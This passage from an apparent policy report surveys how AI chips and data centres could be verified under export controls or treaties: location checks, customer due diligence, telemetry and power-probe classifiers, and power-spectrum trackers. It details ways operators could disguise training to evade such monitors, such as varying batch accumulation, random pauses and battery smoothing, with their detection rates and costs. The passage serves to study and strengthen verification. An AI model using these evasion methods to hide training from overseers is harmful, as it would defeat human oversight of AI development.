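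In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese users. Universities bought some of the chips, and others came through South-East Asia. Kondi also mapped the ownership of an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach their user, and they can be diverted at any of these sales. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has to track these routes and sales with a small staff.

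In the CSET report *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of method to find which would help BIS most: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, delay checks (which CSET calls ping-based location verification) and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

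The authors then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods' costs and the number of diverted chips each was expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any scenario. This is consistent with IAPS's estimate that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Inspections would still be useful, because a failed delay check shows only that a chip's location was not confirmed. CSET would keep them as a supplement, especially for following up on leads.

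CSET thinks location checks would help enforcement modestly. They would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on getting round them. That should deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much, and that delay checks have serious limitations. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

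### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest location-checking system to date is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as an optional way to save power, find overheating chips and spot failing parts. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends telemetry (readings such as power use and temperature) to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia's technical description also includes an integrity check based on attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which chip it is and what software it runs. The service estimates location from telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

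On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due at a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the requirement as a way for these companies to prove where their chips are, and Reuters reported it as a measure against illegal diversion. The tool is free, and customers will be able to use its results in audits by BIS.

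Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large trial, but at most a few per cent of the world's stock, even if each GPU had the computing power of several H100s. Voltgrid News reports that the announcement omitted details including the start date, the chip models covered and what happens to a company that refuses. It also reports that, according to Nvidia, attestation works only on the company's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude the H100.

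A more basic problem is that the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so smugglers can buy through other kinds of customer, such as a university or a shell company that resells its servers. The requirement should still be useful for neoclouds, because one that diverted half its chips would have to explain why those chips had stopped reporting.

### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over backdoors

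Since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, Congress has debated making location checks compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export and oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Supporters say the bill leaves the choice of technology open. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, and it was still not law at the end of the month.

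In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that the company's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays the interview from MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. The November requirement weakens the claim of infeasibility, at least for Nvidia's newest chips and for customers who cooperate.

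The security objection is harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over what it called serious security issues in the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as having revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Its statement included no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and use any secret way in. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the company was also answering American commentators and policymakers who had suggested such switches.

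Supporters of the bill say they agree with Nvidia about kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an American lobbying group for AI safety, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In a delay check, the chip only signs a number, so the verifier learns its rough location but cannot switch it off. The CAIS Action Fund also points out that companies, not the government, would hold the data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to disable a smuggled chip either, and anyone can inspect the code of the program that customers install.

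These replies address what the bill requires, but they do less to reassure a Chinese buyer about what might come next. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss combining reliable location reports with a way to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. They see this as an alternative to restricting more countries, and they may be right, but a buyer who reads the paper has grounds to suspect that location checks are a first step towards deactivation. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check needs, including readings of power and memory use, which can reveal something about a customer's work. A program that only signs messages, with code that both sides can examine, would be easier to accept.

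### Who is using the chip?

A chip can pass every location check while a forbidden customer uses it from another continent. The customer sends code and data to the data centre and receives results over the internet, which does not affect how long the chip takes to respond to a nearby landmark. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a better argument for adding a check on who uses the chips than for rejecting location tracking, as the article does, because a smuggler who cannot move chips has more reason to rent them.

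The second check is to identify the customer, as banks do. A cloud provider finds out which legal entity is renting the chips, traces the people and companies that own or control it, and checks them against lists of restricted parties. It has to repeat this whenever the ownership changes. Avellar lists customer checks among the measures that could be in place in about a year.

In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence, just as its parent would. The requirement covered companies that buy chips but not those that rent them.

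On 16 November 2026 BIS published an interim final rule aimed at the gap. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes checking whether anyone in those countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the licences.

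BIS issued the rule without the usual period for public comment, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access provisions worldwide. Nvidia also supports a law that would explicitly authorise the provisions, which suggests that their legal basis may be open to challenge.

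Due diligence depends on the provider's ability and willingness to trace owners. C4ADS needed government records, trade data and company filings to map a single importer. A cloud salesperson has less time, and the prospect of a large contract is a strong reason not to look too closely. A restricted company can rent through a front company in a permitted country, or from a customer who sublets part of its allocation. The rule makes the provider responsible for checking ownership, but somebody still has to audit the provider, which may be in a country where BIS has few staff.

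Large customers using false names are easier to catch than small ones, just as large hidden sites are easier to find. A provider may never notice a customer who rents eight chips under a false name, but one who wants 5,000 for three months is worth investigating properly. Splitting the order among ten providers would make each part less conspicuous, but it would also slow down training because the chips would have to exchange gradients over the public internet instead of the fast cables inside one building.

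Even a provider that knows who its customer is may not know what the customer is doing with the chips. It can bill a company for 5,000 chips every month without learning whether the company is using them to train a new model or run an existing one.

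## Telling training from inference by a chip's telemetry and current

A cloud provider that wants to know what a customer is doing with rented chips can start with the telemetry it already has, because software can learn to recognise training from it. Researchers call this workload classification. It has worked well when customers weren't trying to disguise their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Three experiments have since begun to do so.

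### Why training leaves a mark

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as having the model read it. Reading a token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight, and the backward pass adds about four more. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes about

*C* = 6*ND*

operations. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 14 billion operations to read a token and 42 billion to train on it, and the extra operations use extra energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that an operator can move this energy use around or train less, but cannot train without it.

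The verifier cannot tell training from inference by comparing energy use alone, because it does not know how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip running inference at full speed can be just as busy as one in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult examples of non-training work on an H100 and examined the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, it fell within the range for training.

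The pattern over time is more useful, because only training repeats the cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the current dips during the update, and that the phases otherwise differ most clearly in the current's slow fluctuations, below 200 cycles per second.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and is limited by the speed of its arithmetic, as in most of a training step. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and is limited by the speed of its memory. The two phases load the chip so differently that a classifier needs examples of both.

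### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide through standard management software. The readings cover power, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the chip. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The rest included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

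Their software cuts a recording into windows of, for example, 30 seconds and summarises each window as 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, here a collection of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and learns its questions from a different random selection of labelled examples. The share of trees that vote for "training" serves as the probability that the chip was training, and the verifier chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm.

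The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When the researchers left out all the recordings from one GPU model and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy was still above 99%. A classifier that had learned only from a consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, but a verifier would have no reason to build one that way.

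A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a large site. In the earlier example, the classifier would wrongly flag about 245 of the operator's 8,000 customer-serving chips at any given moment. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. The real rate could be higher or lower, because the recordings did not include a server handling many users at once, which is what most inference chips do.

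### A probe on the power cable

Telemetry passes through software before anyone reads it, so its reliability depends on who controls that software. A cloud provider can trust readings from its own machines because customers normally do not control the host computer. A verifier checking the machines' owner has no such assurance. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. An operator could also replay readings recorded while it was following the rules. Rahman and Tajdari accept this problem, and their result holds against an owner only if the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them so that nobody can swap or replay them, and proves that the monitoring software is genuine.

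Gargiulo and Kulp measured only the current in the H200's power cables, without using the chip's own readings. They used a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up the current's magnetic field, and sampled it 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 open models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads (counting an idle chip as one). They made ten five-second recordings of each model doing each task and of each non-AI workload, for a total of 930.

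Their classifier, also a random forest, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. None of the recordings used to build it came from the models it was tested on. Training made up 55% of the recordings, so a classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55%. Accuracy stayed above 92% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256, so a verifier could probably use much simpler equipment.

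The inference recordings were less realistic. They contained only prefill-style forward passes and no decode, so none of the classifier's data came from a chip generating an answer.

An external probe also needs access to the inside of the operator's servers. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably require continuous on-site monitoring and protection against tampering with the probe. The H200 they tested is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but for chips mounted directly on a server's circuit board, the probe would have to attach somewhere else. If each chip needed its own probe, the example data centre would need 20,000. Metering a whole building would take far fewer sensors, but it would blend the signals of thousands of chips.

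### Training in disguise

Both teams then tried to fool their own classifiers. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new programs that disguised training as something else, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it on the programs they had written. Some of the resulting 20 families of disguise got through almost every time before any retraining. Afterwards, the classifier caught every disguise it had been retrained on.

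A real cheater would try to invent a new kind of disguise, so the more telling test is to leave one family of disguises out of the retraining and see whether the classifier still catches it. On average, it caught 95.2% of disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% of all disguises, including those designed with such knowledge. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy over the whole set of recordings.) The classifier caught at least 90% of the disguises in 15 of the 20 families.

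The classifier's worst result, 43%, was against a disguise for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The disguise's designers had studied how the classifier worked. The figure is an average over three versions of the disguise. If the misses were random, a cheater would still trigger repeated alarms during a run lasting weeks, but if one version consistently fooled the classifier, watching for longer would not help.

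Rahman and Tajdari treat inside knowledge of the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That may be too optimistic for a treaty between rivals. A state will want to examine foreign monitoring software before letting it into its data centres, and its engineers would gain much the same knowledge by doing so.

Detection was much better when training used several chips. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of this disguised training, including disguises of kinds it had not learned from, because the chips also have to exchange data in a way that is hard to conceal. This is encouraging because any training run large enough to matter to a treaty needs thousands of chips, although the largest test used eight, all in one server.

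Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 models. When they retrained their classifier without the disguise being tested, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which again hid light fine-tuning, was caught between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current during a weight update raised this to at least 98%, but the rule also caused some false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it.

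Disguising training cut its speed by 28% to 69%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, across the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown. A run that would normally take 90 days would take between 125 and 293 days, unless the operator used more chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguising training is not economically viable for frontier models. A company might well agree, but a determined government could see the slowdown as a delay of about a year. At worst, the operator needs about 3.3 times as much computing power, which is roughly how much the world's AI computing capacity has grown each year since 2022.

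Some disguises may also be easier to spot from outside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power its GPU reported. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Under several of the disguises, it drew 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy. The GPU's readings do not show that activity.

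### Modelling only the permitted work

Both classifiers have to learn what training looks like, and they are weakest against disguises nobody anticipated. Kimpson avoided this by modelling only the declared work, an approach Scher and Thiergart had described in 2024. He used the same type of probe and chip as Gargiulo and Kulp.

The declared work in this experiment was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson used recordings of these to build an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. It repeatedly divides the data at random until each window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer divisions to separate, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that it flagged the 5% of windows with the highest scores. An alarm required flags on three out of five consecutive windows.

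The forest was fitted without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often normal customer traffic would trigger false alarms. The half hour of decode produced no alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling, and at that rate 8,000 idle chips would raise about 960 false alarms an hour.

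Kimpson's detection rate is not directly comparable with the 43% in the first experiment. His tests did not include disguised light fine-tuning, which was hardest to detect in that experiment, and nobody adapted the disguises to evade his monitor. He also used only one model, with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to his own recordings, which gives a better comparison. The version built with examples of disguised training flagged every window of legitimate prefill as training. The version built without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Differences in measurement may explain some of this, since the rebuilt classifiers were only 91% accurate on the original data. Still, the results suggest that a classifier built in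 one laboratory may be unreliable elsewhere.

Recording the declared work on the operator's own chip avoids that problem but creates another, because the operator controls what the chip runs during the recording. Kimpson distinguishes between loud and silent failures. If the verifier forgets to record some of the declared work, the failure is loud. When idling was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the failure can be silent, because the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and later miss hidden training without any extra alarms to warn the verifier.

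An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail silently. When Kimpson used recordings of idling to set the threshold but not to build the forest, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a small test, a model of decode built from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Inspectors should also run known training on the chip from time to time to check that the alarm still works. But undisguised training is too easy a test, because a partly blinded monitor can still catch it while missing better-hidden training.

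All three methods therefore depend on something the verifier must secure. Rahman and Tajdari's method requires trustworthy readings from the chip, while Gargiulo and Kulp's requires a trustworthy probe and examples that carry over to other chips. Kimpson's also requires a secure probe, but replaces the examples with an honest recording session. For a cloud provider checking its customers, telemetry is the obvious choice because the provider controls the machines and doesn't have to install probes. For rival states, an external probe makes more sense until chips can protect their own readings. Baker and colleagues also favour external sensors, because a verifier could add them to chips that were never designed for verification.

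An alarm from the first two methods means that the chip appears to be training, while an alarm from Kimpson's means only that it is doing something undeclared. His monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every weight update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. His method also requires the operator to declare every kind of work in advance, which is manageable for a company serving a few models but much harder for a cloud provider whose customers can run whatever they like.

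### When training consists mostly of inference

A more basic objection is that the difference between training and inference may be losing its importance. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they perform better when given more computation to do so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the computing thresholds in EU, US and British policy places any obligation on inference. If a developer can train a smaller model and let it think for longer, a limit on training will miss part of what makes the model capable.

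Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether the extra inference happens when customers use a finished model or inside the company as part of training the next one.

For finished models, the evidence so far suggests that limits on training still matter. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with a tenth as much computation needed about 1.6 million output tokens instead of 111,000, or 14 times as many. He gives a higher ratio in his summary, about 25 times. Beyond a certain point, more tokens stopped helping, and models with more training did better at every token budget. The data are limited and do not cover generating many answers and keeping the best,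 so the limit on what more tokens can achieve may be less firm than it looks.

Inference during training is a bigger problem for the methods in this section. *CTRL* (2026) describes a typical step of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question in a set, software scores them, and the chips then run forward and backward passes and update the weights so that good answers become more likely. Writing the answers, known as the rollout, is ordinary inference.

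The rollout often takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured its share at 49% of each step for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 58% when the answers were longer. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and expects the share to grow as models take on longer tasks. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it was 81% for the smaller of two models and 87% for the larger. That stage also used 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all the project's other training stages together. (The project started from existing models, so this leaves out their original training.)

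Suppose the 12,000 training chips in the earlier example were doing reinforcement learning, with 80% of them generating answers and the rest updating the weights. A perfect classifier would label 9,600 of them as inference. Those labels would be correct, but a verifier who counted only the chips labelled as training would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of five. The operator can also run both phases on the same chip, as *CTRL* does, so that honest training looks like a mixture of training and inference. None of the three experiments included reinforcement learning among its training runs, so we don't know how well their methods would handle it.

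If an agreement bans training altogether, the verifier only has to detect weight updates, which reinforcement learning still needs. A limit on the amount of computation is harder to check, because the verifier also has to count the computation used for rollouts. Even under a complete ban on training, an operator could use permitted inference to write high-quality training material and save it for later. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss than the worry about finished models, because the cost of running a standard set of AI tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such material much cheaper to produce.

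Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in checking that chips run only inference from approved models. These checks would support a pause on all training. Lui warns against relying mainly on them, because checking that training stays within agreed limits, though probably harder, would allow some training to continue. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify computation by its purpose rather than as training or inference. Companies would log all their work and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down.

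A chip's power draw doesn't show whether it is generating answers for customers or for a training run, because both involve the same kind of computation. The two uses differ in which model is running and where the answers go.

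## Accounting for a whole data centre's power and computation

A verifier could clamp a single sealed meter around the cable that supplies the building, instead of fitting a probe to every chip. The meter would show only the building's total power draw at any moment.

Even the total power draw is informative for a large training run, because the chips work in step. They all draw high power during the forward and backward passes, and less while they exchange gradients. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes thousands of GPUs raising and lowering their demand together, with smaller swings in inference, where fewer servers may be synchronised. When 12,000 chips move together, the total fluctuates 12,000 times as much as one chip, rather than the roughly 110 times (the square root of 12,000) expected if they varied independently and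 their fluctuations mostly cancelled.

### Following a drifting line

One training step takes roughly a second, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second during training. The power spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, therefore has a narrow peak near 1 hertz. Inference produces no such peak when requests continuously join and leave the batch, because the fluctuations then spread over a broad range of frequencies.

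The line's frequency changes during a run. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at a fixed frequency then misses the line.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) solved this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* with a Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame, it measures the signal's strength at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, divides each measurement by the frame's median, and takes the logarithm. The result, *L*, is high where one frequency stands out from the rest.

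The tracker then looks for a path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that stays on high values of *L* without jumping about. Its score is

*V* = (sum of *L* along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36.

A path can follow a drifting line, but each move to a neighbouring frequency lowers its score by one point. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, by keeping only the best route to each frequency at each frame. The verifier suspects training if the best score exceeds a threshold. The threshold here is about 0.91, which 1% of recordings without a large training run also exceed.

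In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, even when the line drifted widely. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of these runs when the line was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, because the average over a whole cycle is the same wherever the cycle begins. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling, as many instruments do, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

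### Disguises and their cost

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to hide the line from the tracker, and most barely worked. Random pauses between steps hid it in at most 24% of the five-minute windows, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long.

The exception was varying the amount of work in each step. Before each weight update, a training program usually adds up the gradients from several small batches of text. An operator can add up three batches in one step and twenty in the next, which breaks the rhythm while keeping the chips busy. Two versions of this disguise hid 55% and 73% of windows, without reducing the amount of text processed per second.

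The cost is that the model learns less from each piece of text. In a standard approximation, a weight update based on *B* batches makes progress in proportion to

*B* / (*B* + *B*₀),

where *B*₀ depends on how much the gradients differ from batch to batch. The experiment measured a *B*₀ of about 14. Going from 8 batches to 64 therefore uses eight times as much text for only about 2.3 times as much progress.

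To measure the penalty, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters. One disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same loss, and the other, which hides fewer windows, required 267% more. A sensible cheater would therefore choose the first, whose penalty fell to 81% after tuning the training settings. With a penalty of 81% to 93%, a 90-day run would take 163 to 174 days on the same chips. The penalty for a frontier model could be quite different. Under the formula, it is smaller when an operator's normal batches are small compared with *B*₀.

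### False alarms and longer observation

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them. An honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.9), or more than 1,000 a year. If the windows were independent, it would have about a 6% chance (0.99²⁸⁸) of getting through a day without one.

Combining the windows before raising an alarm avoids most of this. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. They keep a running total, which starts at 1, and for each window multiply it by 1/(2√*p*), where *p* is the fraction of simulated windows that score at least as high. A score just inside the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while a middling score multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five such top-1% scores in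 a row (5⁵ = 3,125) or a longer run of moderately high ones.

For an honest operator the multiplier averages 1, so the chance that the total ever gets that high is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest data centres set off an alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit. But the guarantee depends on the windows being independent, and a real site that ran the same repetitive job every night could produce suspicious windows for hours at a time.

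This test also makes disguises less effective, because they have to keep working all day. Within six hours, it detected every run that used the weaker disguise. With the stronger disguise, it detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched.

That 87% is an average over training runs with different rhythms, and a cheater can choose its rhythm. The stronger disguise worked best at about 0.9 to 1.3 cycles per second. If all the runs that escaped detection were in that range, an operator that chose a rhythm in it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of going undetected for the day.

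### From simulation to a real building

All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who had built it to study the stability of power grids but could not test it quantitatively because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and did not check it against measured readings. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of H100 chips ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and published the data, but they too had to use a model to scale the readings up to a whole facility.

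There is some evidence that the rhythm of a real data centre's workload is visible from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion, which contained a regular swing at about 0.4 hertz. Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but it came from a data centre's workload. That frequency is within the tracker's search range, but we can't tell from this record how often the tracker would succeed or how many other workloads look similar.

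Several things other than training probably also produce lines in the power spectrum. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of documents overnight, may repeat the same cycle of computing and communicating. An A100's power management produces a line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz when the chip's load varies. In another simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate classifiers on five kinds of work other than training, including inference requests arriving in regular pulses. The classifiers labelled each kind as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier could keep a list of harmless lines for each site and ignore them, but an operator that knew the list could make its training cycle repeat at one of those frequencies.

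The simulated training run also used 90% of the site's AI power. The tracker still found the run when its share fell to 20%, but in that test the rest of the power went mainly to other, smaller training jobs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tracker could find a small run hidden among thousands of chips serving customers. Reinforcement learning, which can consist mostly of inference, may be even harder to detect.

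Batteries could remove the line altogether without slowing the training, by discharging while the chips compute and recharging while they communicate, so that the meter's reading stays flat. An operator may have an innocent reason to install them, because large power swings can destabilise the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits a data centre's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. This limit is less than 1% of the power of a site like Colossus 2, whereas the simulation assumed that a training run's power drops by about 30% in each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) describes batteries and filters for individual racks that spread such drops over thirty seconds or more.

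If the battery serves the whole building or a row of racks, the verifier can meter the power between the battery and the chips. It can also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs meters there too, not just one for the building.

The operator must also have no power source that bypasses the meter. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that a data centre's switch to backup generators can look the same from the grid as a fall in its workload. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the electricity the grid delivers with the power measured inside the declared facility. This could expose power diverted to hidden chips on the same site, but the paper leaves the details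 to future work.

The verifier expects to see a line in the spectrum at a site that is allowed to train, so the line doesn't indicate wrongdoing. The operator in the example has declared that 12,000 of its chips are training a model. The verifier needs to know whether the run is as large as declared, and it can't tell that from the line.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting addresses the amount. The verifier estimates how much computation a data centre carried out, adds up the computation in all the declared jobs, and looks for a gap. The estimate is

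computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is rarely close to 100%, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% utilisation would do about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶.

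If the declared jobs account for 95% of this, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the output of 5,000 of the chips. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, that is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 8.6 trillion tokens. An operator that diverted the same amount every month would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old US reporting rule, in about nineteen months.

Avellar proposes a version of this calculation for cloud companies, in case the United States limits how much computation they may sell to certain foreign customers. An auditor would calculate each customer's total computation from the provider's records and check it against the chip-hours on the customer's bill. A chip-hour, the usual billing unit, is one chip running for one hour. Because customers could split their work among several providers, the providers would also have to share information.

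### The uncertainty in utilisation

The number of chips and the hours they ran are fairly easy to check, for example with electricity meters on the units that supply each server. Utilisation is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software.

Suppose the operator says its chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, but its engineers secretly raised this to 50%. The site can then do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in the month instead of 1.04 × 10²⁶. The accounts omit the extra 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is five times the 5% gap.

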